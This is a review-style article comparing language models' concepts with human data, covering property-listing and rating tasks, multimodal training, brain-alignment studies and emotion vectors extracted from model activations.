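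Verbal associations made up only 26% of people's answers. Sensorimotor properties made up 34%, internal states and emotions 33%, and social situations 8%. The mix varied greatly from word to word. "Fitness" was in a group of nouns that drew mostly sensory and motor answers, "nightmare" and "criticism" were in a more emotional group, and "theory" and "dignity" were in a mainly verbal one.

These lists are an imperfect guide to concepts. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* warns that some parts of a meaning are hard to put into words. *Clustering, hierarchical organization, and the topography of abstract and concrete nouns* argues that listing suits abstract nouns poorly because they lack a clear hierarchy such as "animal", "dog", "collie". It recommends ratings instead. Bodily feelings may be among the things people rarely write down, since only about 1% of the German answers were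 interoceptive.

People also seem to use both word association and simulation, the partial replay of experience that Barsalou described, when they list properties. In *Property generation reflects word association and situated simulation*, Santos, Chaigneau and colleagues (2011) found that answers with a linguistic link to the word tended to come first, and descriptions of objects and situations later. For example, *Emotional words can be embodied or disembodied* gives "hive" as an immediate response to "bee", from "beehive". Santos and colleagues attribute the early answers to word association and the later ones to simulation. If they are right, a system with only word association should list too many verbal associations.

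### Twenty-one models and 293 nouns

In *The Grounding Gap*, researchers gave English translations of 293 of the German nouns to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and much smaller open models. Each model went through the nouns ten times, listing four properties per noun each time. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted the answers into the four categories.

The models gave substantially more verbal associations than people did and named substantially fewer emotions and internal states. Their overall shares of sensorimotor and social answers were close to people's.

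A model can match an overall share and still get the individual words wrong. Suppose that sensorimotor properties make up 60% of people's answers for "fitness", 30% for "nightmare" and 10% for "theory". A model with shares of 10%, 30% and 60% has the same average but puts the words in the opposite order. The researchers therefore compared the shares word by word. If $p_{w,c}$ is the share of people's answers to word $w$ that fall into category $c$, and $m_{w,c}$ is the model's share, then the model's score is

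$$\bar r = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c} \mathrm{corr}_w\,(p_{w,c},\, m_{w,c}),$$

the correlation across words, averaged over the four categories.

The highest score was about 0.37, and the paper estimates the human ceiling at 0.97. The table shows seven of the models. Its last two columns come from the paper's other two tasks, a guessing game and a set of ratings.

| Model | Listing (293 nouns) | Guessing game (236 words) | Ratings (751 nouns) |
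|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.317 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.281 | 0.717 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.169 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.270 | 0.309 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.170 | 0.719 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 | 0.259 | 0.706 |

Larger models did not reliably do better at listing associations. Llama 3.1 scored 0.283 with 8 billion parameters and 0.375 with 70 billion, but the largest Gemma 3 scored lower than the smallest, and the most capable commercial models ranked in the middle or lower. On internal states and emotions alone, Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.46 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.16. Random variation in the models' lists explains little of this. Running Gemma 3 4B a hundred times instead of ten raised its score by only about 0.01.

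The ceiling of 0.97 is probably too high, however. The German study published only summaries for each word, so the researchers had to estimate how well two groups of people would agree. A standard formula relates the correlation between two individuals, $r_1$, to the correlation between the averages of two groups of $n$ people:

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r_1}{1 + (n-1)\,r_1}.$$

With ten people per word, a ceiling of 0.97 requires two individuals to correlate at about 0.79, even though each wrote only three or four answers. In the guessing game, where the researchers had every participant's answers, the same formula implies a correlation between individuals of about 0.25. If people agreed only that well about the German nouns, the ceiling for groups of ten would be about 0.77. This figure is rough because the two tasks differ, but the best model's score would still be only half that ceiling.

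### Clues for a guessing game

The second experiment uses words and instructions from a study of emotion concepts by Kelly and colleagues. Participants write five short clues to help a partner guess the word. Suggested clues for "dejected" include "slumped", "after you've failed" and "feel hopeless". Participants are told not to use synonyms or write whatever comes to mind, so the task is closer to definition than to free association.

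The paper also uses different categories, which separate clues about what kind of thing the word names, its properties, the situations in which it occurs, and people's inner states. On 236 abstract words, half of them emotion words, the best model score was about 0.33 according to the paper's main text, but its full results list 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The human ceiling was 0.91. The gap appears under very different instructions, so it can't come only from how models interpret a request to be spontaneous.

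The models scored higher on concrete words, between 0.29 and 0.53. The researchers take this improvement as evidence that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but the human ceiling on concrete words was at least 0.92, so the models fell well short there too. The models' agreement with each other is a better reason to treat abstract words as special. The leading models correlated much more strongly with one another than with people on abstract words, while the two kinds of correlation were similar on concrete words. The same software sorted the answers for both types of word, so a shared coder can't easily explain the difference on abstract words.

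### When the question names the dimension

The researchers then gave the same 21 models a rating task from Troche, Crutch and Reilly (2017), *Defining a Conceptual Topography of Word Concreteness*. Participants rate how strongly they relate each of 751 nouns to 14 dimensions, including colour, sound, emotion, morality, social life and time, on a scale from 1 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings. The main text of *The Grounding Gap* gives a human ceiling of 0.89, but the calculation in its appendix gives 0.78. If the lower figure is right, the best models match human ratings about as closely as the human data can measure.

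The paper pools emotion and morality with other dimensions, such as thought and polarity (whether a word is positive or negative), into an "internal" score and does not report them separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.79 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.73. The smaller Llama 3.1 models had similar scores, with 0.74 for the 8B version and 0.75 for the 70B version. A model could have a high pooled score and still do poorly on morality, so these scores are weak evidence about moral concepts in particular.

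Most of the improvement with size was on the sensory dimensions. Llama 3.1's score on these rose from −0.16 to 0.73 between its 8B and 70B versions, and Gemma 3's rose from −0.09 to 0.70 between 4B and 27B. Scores for movement did not improve consistently with size, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12, which fits the weakness on bodily action that Xu and colleagues found in older models.

Gemma 3 shows the contrast between the two tasks most clearly. The largest version's average score on the ratings was more than double the smallest version's, but its score on the listing task was lower, so its lists were no more humanlike.

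Part of the difference between 0.76 and 0.37 may still come from the choice of words. The rating task mixes concrete and abstract nouns, and a model can reach a good correlation for visual form just by rating "piano" above "truth". The listing task includes only abstract nouns, so it requires finer distinctions, such as whether "criticism" is more emotional than "theory". Ratings of the same 293 nouns would make the comparison fairer.

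An older experiment found a similar contrast with concrete words. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to list the features of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Five lists per word produced 580 different features and 786 word-feature pairs. They then asked about every possible pair, such as whether alligators are ectothermic, and GPT-3 answered yes for 7,845. Distances between words matched human distances better when calculated from these confirmed features than from the original lists. GPT-3 may have answered yes too often, since it did so for 45% of all pairs, but it evidently had far more usable information about these things than it listed.

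Suresh and colleagues mainly tested whether different tasks reveal the same arrangement of concepts. They compared feature lists, choices of which of two words was closer to a third, and direct ratings of similarity. For people, distances between concepts in one task explained between 72% and 96% of the variation in distances in another. For GPT-3, the direct ratings explained less than half of the variation in the results of either other task. Its confirmed features and its three-word choices agreed better, at 72%, so the direct ratings caused much of the inconsistency. *The Grounding Gap* found a similar dependence on the task in much newer models, so the problem may not be specific to GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

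### Features for emotion and the senses

A model that seldom lists emotions might still encode them while it reads the request. To test this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders on two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They had Gemini write ten riddle-like sentences for each of 426 nouns with strong sensorimotor, emotional, social or abstract ratings. Each sentence ended in its noun. One for "surprise" described friends who seem to forget a birthday, then jump out of the dark. The researchers removed the final noun and recorded which autoencoder features were active just before Gemma would produce it. They kept every feature that was active for at least five nouns of the same kind.

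They then measured these features while Gemma read requests to list the properties of the 751 nouns from the rating task. For most of the 14 dimensions, the best feature's activation had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. The correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time. Picking the best of many features inflates these correlations, but chance explains little of their size. With 751 nouns, the best of 10,000 unrelated features would typically reach only about 0.15.

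In Gemma 3 4B, one feature that responds to edible food correlated with people's sensory ratings at 0.58, although the model's own sensory ratings correlated slightly negatively with people's. Another feature, which responds to emotional and motivational states, correlated with the internal dimensions at 0.65. The feature labels are approximate, and many features were also active on words outside their labeled category. Even so, these correlations show that a small model can encode information that doesn't appear in its ratings.

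The researchers also tested whether such features influence the lists by repeating the first experiment with Gemma 3 4B while holding one feature at a high fixed value. The feature for internal states raised the share of emotional and internal answers by 9.4%, the social feature raised social answers by 14.7%, and the sensory feature raised sensorimotor answers by 5.3%. These effects are in the expected direction, but the researchers compared them with the unsteered model, so the results don't show how much amplifying an unrelated feature equally strongly would have changed the lists.

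Steering of this kind would not make the lists resemble people's, because it pushes every list towards emotion, whether the word is "nightmare" or "theory", while people mention emotion far more for some words than for others. The researchers treat the test only as a check that they had labelled the features correctly.

### Translation, instructions and coding

The models read English translations of nouns that people had seen in German, which must account for some of the mismatch. For example, Harpaintner and colleagues group "present" with "theory" and "dignity", so the German participants were presumably thinking of the present time, but a model could reasonably take the word to mean a gift and list ribbons and birthdays. Translation is unlikely to explain most of the gap, though, because the guessing game used English words from the start and its scores were just as low. Suresh and colleagues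 also found that feature lists from Dutch speakers and three-word choices from English speakers gave nearly the same arrangement of tools and reptiles. That result may not extend to abstract words, whose meanings could differ more between languages.

People and models received slightly different instructions. Harpaintner and colleagues gave people the example "hallucination", with the answers "colorful", "loud" and "hearing voices", which may have encouraged them to think of the senses. The models' example was "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". This gave models one answer of each kind, including an emotion, so if the example had any effect, it should have made their lists more emotional. People could also skip a word or stop early, but the models had to give exactly four answers. If Santos and colleagues are right that people's later answers draw more on simulation,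 word associations should have made up a larger share of the shorter human lists.

A more serious concern is that a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted the answers. It agreed with an expert's labels on only 67% of them, compared with 77% agreement between the two coders in the German study. Many of these errors cancel out because each model gave forty answers per noun. Using hand-coded labels for three leading models changed the average correlation by only about 0.014 and each category's share by roughly two percentage points, so random coding errors can't account for the gap.

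A difference in definitions could matter more. In the German study, the category of internal states and emotions also included answers that describe someone's character and imply a judgement of the concept. The instructions for Flash-Lite omit that part, so it may have counted answers such as "honest" or "cruel" as verbal associations, making the models' lists look less emotional than they would under the original definition. Hand-coding would correct this only if the expert applied the fuller definition. A direct test would be to have the same software sort human answers too and measure how much the human shares change. The published answers from the guessing game could be used for this. The coder used there agrees with human labels on 69% of them, slightly more often than two human coders agreed with each other.

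### Sensory language in stories

The models in these experiments had all been tuned as assistants, which might have taught them to write dictionary-like answers. *The Zero Body Problem* (Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) offers some evidence about this by comparing stories that people and 19 models wrote in response to the same 1,000 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. The prompts did not request sensory detail, so the study also tests what models bring up on their own.

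Hicke and colleagues scored each story on twelve scales, using the Lancaster norms and a separate set of concreteness ratings. For a scale $a$, a story with $n$ rated words receives the score

$$S_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(w_i)\, s_a(w_i),$$

where $s_a(w_i)$ is the word's human rating on that scale and $u(w_i)$ gives more weight to words that appear in fewer stories. The method cannot tell a literal use from a figurative one. A sentence about the capacity to love others scored highly for interoception, for instance, without mentioning any bodily sensation.

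Every model differed significantly from the human writers on at least ten of the twelve scales. The Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most scales, while the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models generally used less. In response to one prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash began with a chipped mug of tea and rain on the window, and Phi 4 began with the narrator's "uncanny knack for noticing the peculiarities in everyday life". The average differences were small. Also, the human stories came from Reddit users, whereas half the prompts told the models to write as award-winning authors.

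These results make it hard to argue that a system without a body must leave the senses out of its writing. They fit the listing experiment, where models gave about the same overall share of sensorimotor answers as people. But models from different companies made similar errors in their lists, so the gap between models' and people's lists doesn't by itself explain why model families differ in their fiction.

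Hicke and colleagues considered whether some models had failed to learn sensory language. They trained linear probes on five small language models, most of them older, to predict the sensory scores of human stories. The best probes explained about 85% of the variation in concreteness and between 30% and 60% on most sensory scales. Even these models therefore encoded much of the relevant information, although no probe explained more than about 17% of the variation in torso scores.

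They then examined 44,848 pairs of chatbot answers, published by Anthropic, in which people had preferred one answer to the other. Developers use this kind of feedback to tune models. The rejected answers contained more visual, tactile and concrete language, and more words for most of the body parts. The Llama and Phi models used less sensory language than human writers on the same scales where people had rejected it. The correlation across the twelve scales was 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.83 for Phi 4, whose developer has said that the model was trained on this dataset. For three of the four Gemini models, the correlation was about −0.7.

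This suggests that tuning can reduce sensory language, but the evidence rests on only twelve scales, several of which overlap. The preferred answers might also have been less sensory because they were more formal or discussed different things. The evidence gives little support to the idea that tuning removes emotion. The preferred answers contained slightly more interoceptive language than the rejected ones, and the Lancaster raters treated many words for feelings as interoceptive. If these preferences affected how models list properties, they should have encouraged the kind of answer that the models gave too rarely.

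Neither study includes a model before its assistant tuning, so the effect of tuning on the lists is unknown. Researchers could test an untuned model the same way by giving it several completed human lists and having it continue with the next word.

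## Adding images or human ratings to training

If models differ from people because they lack experience, supplying some should make them more like people, especially in the dimensions that match the experience. Pictures, for example, should improve a model's grasp of how things look more than its grasp of how they taste. Researchers have tried adding pictures, sounds, touch and robot actions to training. An easier approach is to train a model directly on people's ratings of words.

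### Training a chatbot on human ratings

In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of words. They used 3,930 English words from the Lancaster norms, each with a Dutch translation from a similar set of norms. Both sets cover six senses, but only the Lancaster norms cover body parts. The researchers kept 1,572 word pairs for testing. For each word in the other 2,358 pairs, the model answered one question per scale, such as how strongly people experience "apple" by seeing, and training moved its answer towards the human rating. One copy of the model learned from 25,938 English examples and another from 14,148 Dutch ones.

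Both copies improved greatly on the test words. The table shows Spearman correlations with human data. The first two rows compare distances between words, calculated from the models' ratings.

| Test | Untuned | Tuned on English | Tuned on Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances, English words, 11 scales | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Distances, Dutch words, six senses | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Touch ratings, English words | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

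After English training, the correlation was above 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales. The correlation for sight had started at −0.08, so the untuned model had ordered the words slightly worse than chance. Taste rose only from 0.36 to 0.56, which Wu and colleagues attribute to most human taste ratings being close to zero. They also measured the distance $d$ between a model's eleven ratings of a word and the human ones, and converted it to a similarity of $1/(1+d)$. The average similarity rose from 0.16 to 0.41, which implies that the typical error per scale fell from about 1.6 points to about 0.4.

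The gains carried over between languages, even though no test word was a translation of a training word. The Dutch-tuned copy did worse on English words than the English-tuned one, but this may be partly because the English test included five body-part scales and the Dutch-tuned copy wasn't trained on any body-part ratings. It still improved on those scales, with its correlation for distances rising from 0.11 to 0.35. People mostly touch things with their hands, so training on touch ratings probably helped it on the hand scale.

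The gains carried over much less well between tasks. A third copy learned from 800 multiple-choice questions, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Its correlation for touch rose to 0.53, but on five scales, including hearing, smell and interoception, its ratings were no better than the untuned model's. The questions come from *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In that study, tuning the same model on them raised its score from 58% to 79%, compared with 86% for people, so the model can evidently learn to answer the questions without learning to rate words.

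This test of transfer is weaker than it seems, because the third copy was tuned on about a thirtieth as many examples as the English-tuned one, and none of the questions concerned inner sensation. Many were spatial puzzles, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation. Tuning a model on ratings and testing it on the questions would be more informative, because a model that had learned about touch from ratings should also get better at picking out the roughest fruit.

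The ratings must have taught the model more than how people use a rating scale, because a rank correlation does not depend on whether the model's ratings are too high or too low overall. The model learned which words people rate highly, but this doesn't show that the ratings taught it about experience, since it could have used information it already had from text. The simple program that Chen and colleagues trained on word vectors learned from ratings of a similar number of words, and it also predicted the ratings of new words fairly well. Taste was the weakest scale in both studies. The most likely explanation is that the model already had much of the information from text and learned from the human ratings how to apply it to these questions.

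Wu and colleagues go further and say that tuning reorganised the model's internal representations. They cite the near-zero correlation (−0.05) between how accurately the model rated each word before tuning and how accurately it did so afterwards. However, they calculated this from the models' answers, not from activations, so tuning may have changed only how the model turns what it encodes into a rating. Kello and colleagues, after all, had improved other models' ratings for sight without training, by presenting the words differently.

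### Pictures and sounds

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on visual scales, but these are commercial models whose training is largely secret. *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment* (Bavaresco and Fernández, 2025) used small open models, which are easier to match. The starting point is BERT, an older text model. VisualBERT begins with BERT's weights and continues training on captioned pictures. SimCSE and MCSE are versions of BERT trained further on the same million Wikipedia sentences, but MCSE also learned from 83,000 captioned pictures. A fifth model, CLAP, learned from about 630,000 captioned sound clips.

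The human data covered 320 nouns, half for objects and half for events. People had rated the nouns on 48 attributes, including vision, hand action, unpleasantness and harm. Another 36 people had read them during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers compared distances between nouns in the models, the ratings and the scans.

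The text models performed better. BERT's distances correlated with those from the 48 attributes at 0.53, SimCSE's at 0.52, MCSE's at 0.45 and CLAP's at only 0.03. With the brain data, the correlation was 0.23 for BERT, close to the 0.27 for the human ratings, and about 0.12 for VisualBERT. The researchers then used BERT's distances to predict VisualBERT's. The part that BERT could not predict had a correlation of 0.00 with the brain data, so the pictures had apparently added nothing relevant.

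Pictures should help more with "submarine" than with an event that has no typical appearance. The results partly fit this, since BERT's lead over VisualBERT was significant for events but not for objects. But neither picture-trained model beat its text-only counterpart, even for objects. The comparison combined all 48 attributes into a single distance, so it can't show whether pictures improved the models on the vision attribute while making them worse on the harm attribute.

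Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, using some of the same models. They compared ten models with brain scans of 16 people thinking about the meanings of 180 words, such as "bird" and "dance". Each word appeared in six sentences and, separately, with six pictures.

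In the sentence condition, where VisualBERT received no pictures, its correlation with brain activity was 0.10 in the language network and 0.09 in the visual network, both significantly higher than BERT's. Removing the part that BERT could predict did not significantly change these correlations, whereas in the earlier study no correlation had remained.

In the picture condition, VisualBERT's correlation in the visual network was 0.48, but it was given the same pictures as the people, and the text models were not. When the researchers withheld the pictures, the correlations fell sharply for four of the six picture-trained models, including VisualBERT. VisualBERT and another older model, LXMERT, still did better than BERT. Of two newer models that can chat about images, IDEFICS2 still did better than the text model it was built from, but LLaVA did worse than its own text model in the visual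 network. With sentences, neither was significantly better than its text model.

Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that the isolated nouns in the earlier study brought little visual knowledge to mind. This is plausible, because participants only had to rate how often they encountered each thing. Yet the isolated nouns produced higher correlations, 0.23 for BERT compared with at most 0.10 for any model in the sentence condition. The nouns came from eight distinct categories, such as food, tools and vehicles, which may have made their arrangement easier to match. The two studies also examined different brain regions, so we can't tell from them whether VisualBERT's concepts are more humanlike than BERT's.

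Chatbots' ratings of words also provide mixed evidence. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 with the Llama 3.2 Vision models, which add vision to it, giving both only text. The larger vision model's concreteness ratings were somewhat closer to human ones, especially for concrete words. But the smaller vision model also answered 77.5% of ordinary text questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for its text counterpart, and did better even on the most abstract questions. This broad improvement suggests that the models differed in more than their exposure to pictures.

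Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, found the reverse with another family of models. On a concreteness scale from 1 to 5, the typical error was 0.75 for the text model Qwen2.5 and 0.98 for its vision counterpart when neither was given a picture. Giving the vision model a photograph retrieved for each word reduced its error on concrete words from 1.14 to 0.82, but raised it on abstract words from 0.77 to 1.07. The photographs tended to raise its ratings, as if finding a picture for an abstract word made the word more concrete. People who rated words beside similar photographs showed no comparable decline in accuracy.

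### Touch, action and simulated bodies

Touch and movement are closer to the scales on which models did worst, but recent studies of them seldom test whether models' concepts are humanlike. According to the survey *Tactile-based Multimodal Fusion in Embodied Intelligence* (2026), datasets that pair touch with language are still small and mostly label properties such as hardness and roughness. A model trained on them could learn to recognise a rough surface without its concept of "comfort" becoming more like people's.

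Adding a sensor also doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. *TouchBench* (2026), which tests models on physical properties, describes one system that was 67.4% accurate whether it received the right touch data, data from another recording, or none.

*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison with people for action. It used brain scans of 32 people playing Atari-style video games to compare ordinary vision-language models with models further trained to operate computer interfaces. Both kinds of model predicted brain activity about equally well overall, but in the action-trained models, much more of the information that predicted it came specifically from prompts that asked for the next move. Action training therefore changed how the models represented the game, but the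 study did not test concepts such as "run" or "grasp".

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a small network to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a simulated grid world. Part of its visual system had already been trained to classify photographs, but its representations of the instructions came only from learning to act on them. Milano and Nolfi then compared each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours in this network with those in text models such as Llama. About 70% were the same, compared with 13% for random vectors. They take this as evidence that language and action organise meaning in a shared way. But the 108 instructions are every combination of six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so shared words could produce many of the shared neighbours. The nearest neighbour matched only about 5% of the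 time. The study also includes no human data, so it can't show that learning to act made the network's concepts more humanlike.

In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026) gave two artificial agents images, sounds and simulated internal bodily signals, and had them develop shared signs for emotion categories. Exchanging signs brought the agents' categories closer together, even when their bodily signals followed systematically different patterns. If people work the same way, they can share a concept of fear without having identical bodily reactions. The agents are not language models, though, so the result doesn't show what bodily signals would add to a concept learned from text.

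### Separating pictures from the rest of training

Even the most closely matched pairs of models differ in more than whether they were trained on images. Unlike BERT, VisualBERT was trained on both images and their captions, which describe visible scenes far more often than ordinary text does. Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that caption language may itself shift a model's representations towards concrete meanings.

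The result can also depend on which text model is used for comparison. Yang and colleagues compared four vision-language models with text models on their questions about the senses and found an average gain of only 2.3 percentage points. They paired one of the four, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL tuned to follow instructions, with a text model that had no such tuning. Qwen2-VL scored 1.9 points higher on visual questions and 1.1 points higher on the others. Compared with the instruction-tuned text model, which they also tested, it scored 5.9 points higher on visual questions and 3.6 points lower on the others, and only this second comparison suggests a benefit specific to sight.

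A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one text model on identical captions, one with the right pictures and one with the pictures shuffled. If $A$ is a copy's agreement with human ratings on a given scale, the specific benefit of pictures for sight is

$$\left(A^{\text{right}}_{\text{sight}} - A^{\text{shuffled}}_{\text{sight}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{right}}_{\text{taste}} - A^{\text{shuffled}}_{\text{taste}}\right).$$

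The first bracket removes the effect of the captions and the extra training. Subtracting the second removes any general improvement unrelated to sight. Researchers could test touch or sound in the same way, but interoception would be harder because a recording of someone's heartbeat captures only a small part of what panic feels like, whereas a photograph shows much of what people know about how an apple looks.

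## Emotion concepts inside the model

A model that seldom lists emotions can still encode them in its activations. Several teams have looked for emotion concepts there since 2025. Most compare their findings with a pattern psychologists first saw in people's judgements of words.

### Pleasant or unpleasant, calm or excited

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as good and bad or fast and slow. Ratings on many scales rose and fell together, and three factors explained much of the variation: evaluation, potency and activity. Evaluation, or how good something seems, explained the most and corresponds roughly to valence. Activity corresponds to arousal.

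In 1977, James Russell and Albert Mehrabian had 300 people rate 151 emotion terms for pleasure, arousal and dominance. In 1980, Russell placed emotions around a circle, with valence increasing from left to right and arousal from bottom to top. Excitement is at the upper right, contentment at the lower right, gloom at the lower left and fear at the upper left.

As Sun, Yan and colleagues explain in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), Russell treated valence and arousal as dimensions of "core affect", a continuous background state. A position on the circle describes this state, which becomes an emotion only when someone attributes it to a cause and gives it a name from their culture. For example, a pleasant, highly activated state might become excitement once the person connects it with an unexpected gift.

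Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, point out that psychologists increasingly arrange emotions in a V instead of a circle, because very pleasant and very unpleasant states both tend to be more arousing than neutral ones. Other researchers doubt that two dimensions are enough, and Cowen and Keltner (2017) distinguished 27 categories in people's reports of their feelings. The ratings used as a benchmark for models record how people judge emotion words, not what their bodies are doing.

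### From stories to emotion vectors

The most detailed study of a model's emotion concepts is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The researchers examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, using 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write short stories about a character with that feeling, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue, thoughts, surroundings and physical sensations.

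The researchers then recorded the model's activations on these 205,200 stories, mostly at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They skipped the first 49 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each story, since the emotion may take a few sentences to become clear. For each emotion $e$, they calculated a concept direction $u_e$ by subtracting the average activation over all the stories from the average over that emotion's stories.

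Some of these vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To clean them, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions $p_1, p_2, \dots$ that account for half the variation among them, and removed those directions from each vector:

$$v_e = u_e - \sum_j (u_e \cdot p_j)\, p_j.$$

Sofroniew and colleagues expect the method to work for many other concepts, and another team has used a similar method to extract a direction for pain.

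The researchers also tested the vectors on material other than stories, because vectors derived from stories might only detect their vocabulary. They wrote twelve messages in which a user describes a situation without naming the intended emotion, and measured the model's activations just before its reply. A message about a dog's death increased activation along the "sad" vector, and one about a break-in did the same for "afraid". All twelve increased activation along "loving", which fits the model's tendency to reply with sympathy.

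A stricter test compared two messages that differed only in a number. In both, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which could be fatal. Early layers showed no clear difference between the messages. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was much more active for the larger dose, even though the user expressed only relief. Since the wording was the same, frightening words cannot explain this result. The model must have combined the dose with what it had learned about the drug.

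### How the emotions are arranged

Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to see how the 171 vectors relate. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained about 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained about 15% and separated serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones.

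Russell and Mehrabian had published ratings for 45 of the words. The first component correlated with their pleasure ratings at 0.81, and the second with their arousal ratings at 0.66. In the norms for ordinary words, people agreed much less about arousal than about valence. Claude's correlation for arousal may therefore be almost as high as human agreement allows, while its correlation for valence is probably below that limit. This comparison is rough because the 45 words all name emotions.

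In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated this part of the study with the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has had no training as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set from the same prompts, then recorded Gemma's activations on them. The valence correlation was 0.72 and the arousal correlation was 0.67. With only 45 words, neither result is statistically distinguishable from Claude's.

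Hollowell's follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), applied the method to Gemma 2 models of three sizes, each with and without assistant tuning. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two other small models and also varied which of the two wrote the stories. The table shows the correlations with human ratings.

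| Model studied | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, tuned | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
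| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The last four rows give each model's best layer and use a different set of human ratings, so small differences from the other rows mean little. Every model has a clear valence axis, whatever its size or training. Larger Gemma 2 models spread the differences between emotions over more directions, but their valence correlations were barely higher than the smallest model's. Assistant tuning changed the arrangement of emotions very little.

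Models differ in where valence appears. Van der Ben and colleagues found that it was strongest in the early layers of Gemma-4-E4B and then faded, but in Apertus-8B it was absent until about halfway through the network. A researcher who copied the two-thirds rule from the Claude study could therefore miss most of the valence signal in some models.

Arousal is much less stable. It depended heavily on the source of the stories, and van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories varied more in intensity and in bodily signs of excitement. It also varies by layer. In the smallest base Gemma 2 model, Hollowell found a correlation of 0.50 at one layer and 0.66 at the next, a difference almost as large as the one between the smallest and largest base models. In the 27B model, arousal consistently matched the second component only in later layers. Hollowell therefore counts valence as replicated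 but not arousal, despite the near-identical correlation.

The number of emotions tested also affects how well a single component captures arousal. Using 27 emotion labels, Sun and colleagues found that no single component of Llama 3.1 8B's emotion vectors captured arousal well, with a best correlation of 0.54. When Hollowell reduced the 171 emotions to random sets of 27, the typical correlation in Gemma fell to 0.43, which seems to explain the apparent disagreement between the two studies. A weighted combination of several components did recover arousal in Llama, with a correlation of 0.87, so the vectors contained information about arousal, but it was not one of the main ways they differed.

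### What the words alone supply

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this arrangement surprising and expected that much simpler word vectors might show it too. Hollowell tested this with Gemma's embedding table, which assigns each token a fixed vector before the first layer. Hollowell averaged these fixed vectors over the same stories to build emotion vectors, which correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.48 but with ratings of arousal at only 0.18. The other five Gemma 2 models gave almost the same results, although in the 2B and 9B models the valence correlation appeared only after the cleaning step.

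Much of the match on valence therefore requires only a record of which words occur together, not an understanding of the stories. Arousal seems to require context. "Waiting", for example, can be calm on a beach and frantic outside an operating theatre. Sun and colleagues make the same point about single words. Across 44,728 English words, positions on the valence axis they found in Llama correlated with human ratings at 0.71, but positions on the arousal axis correlated at only 0.23.

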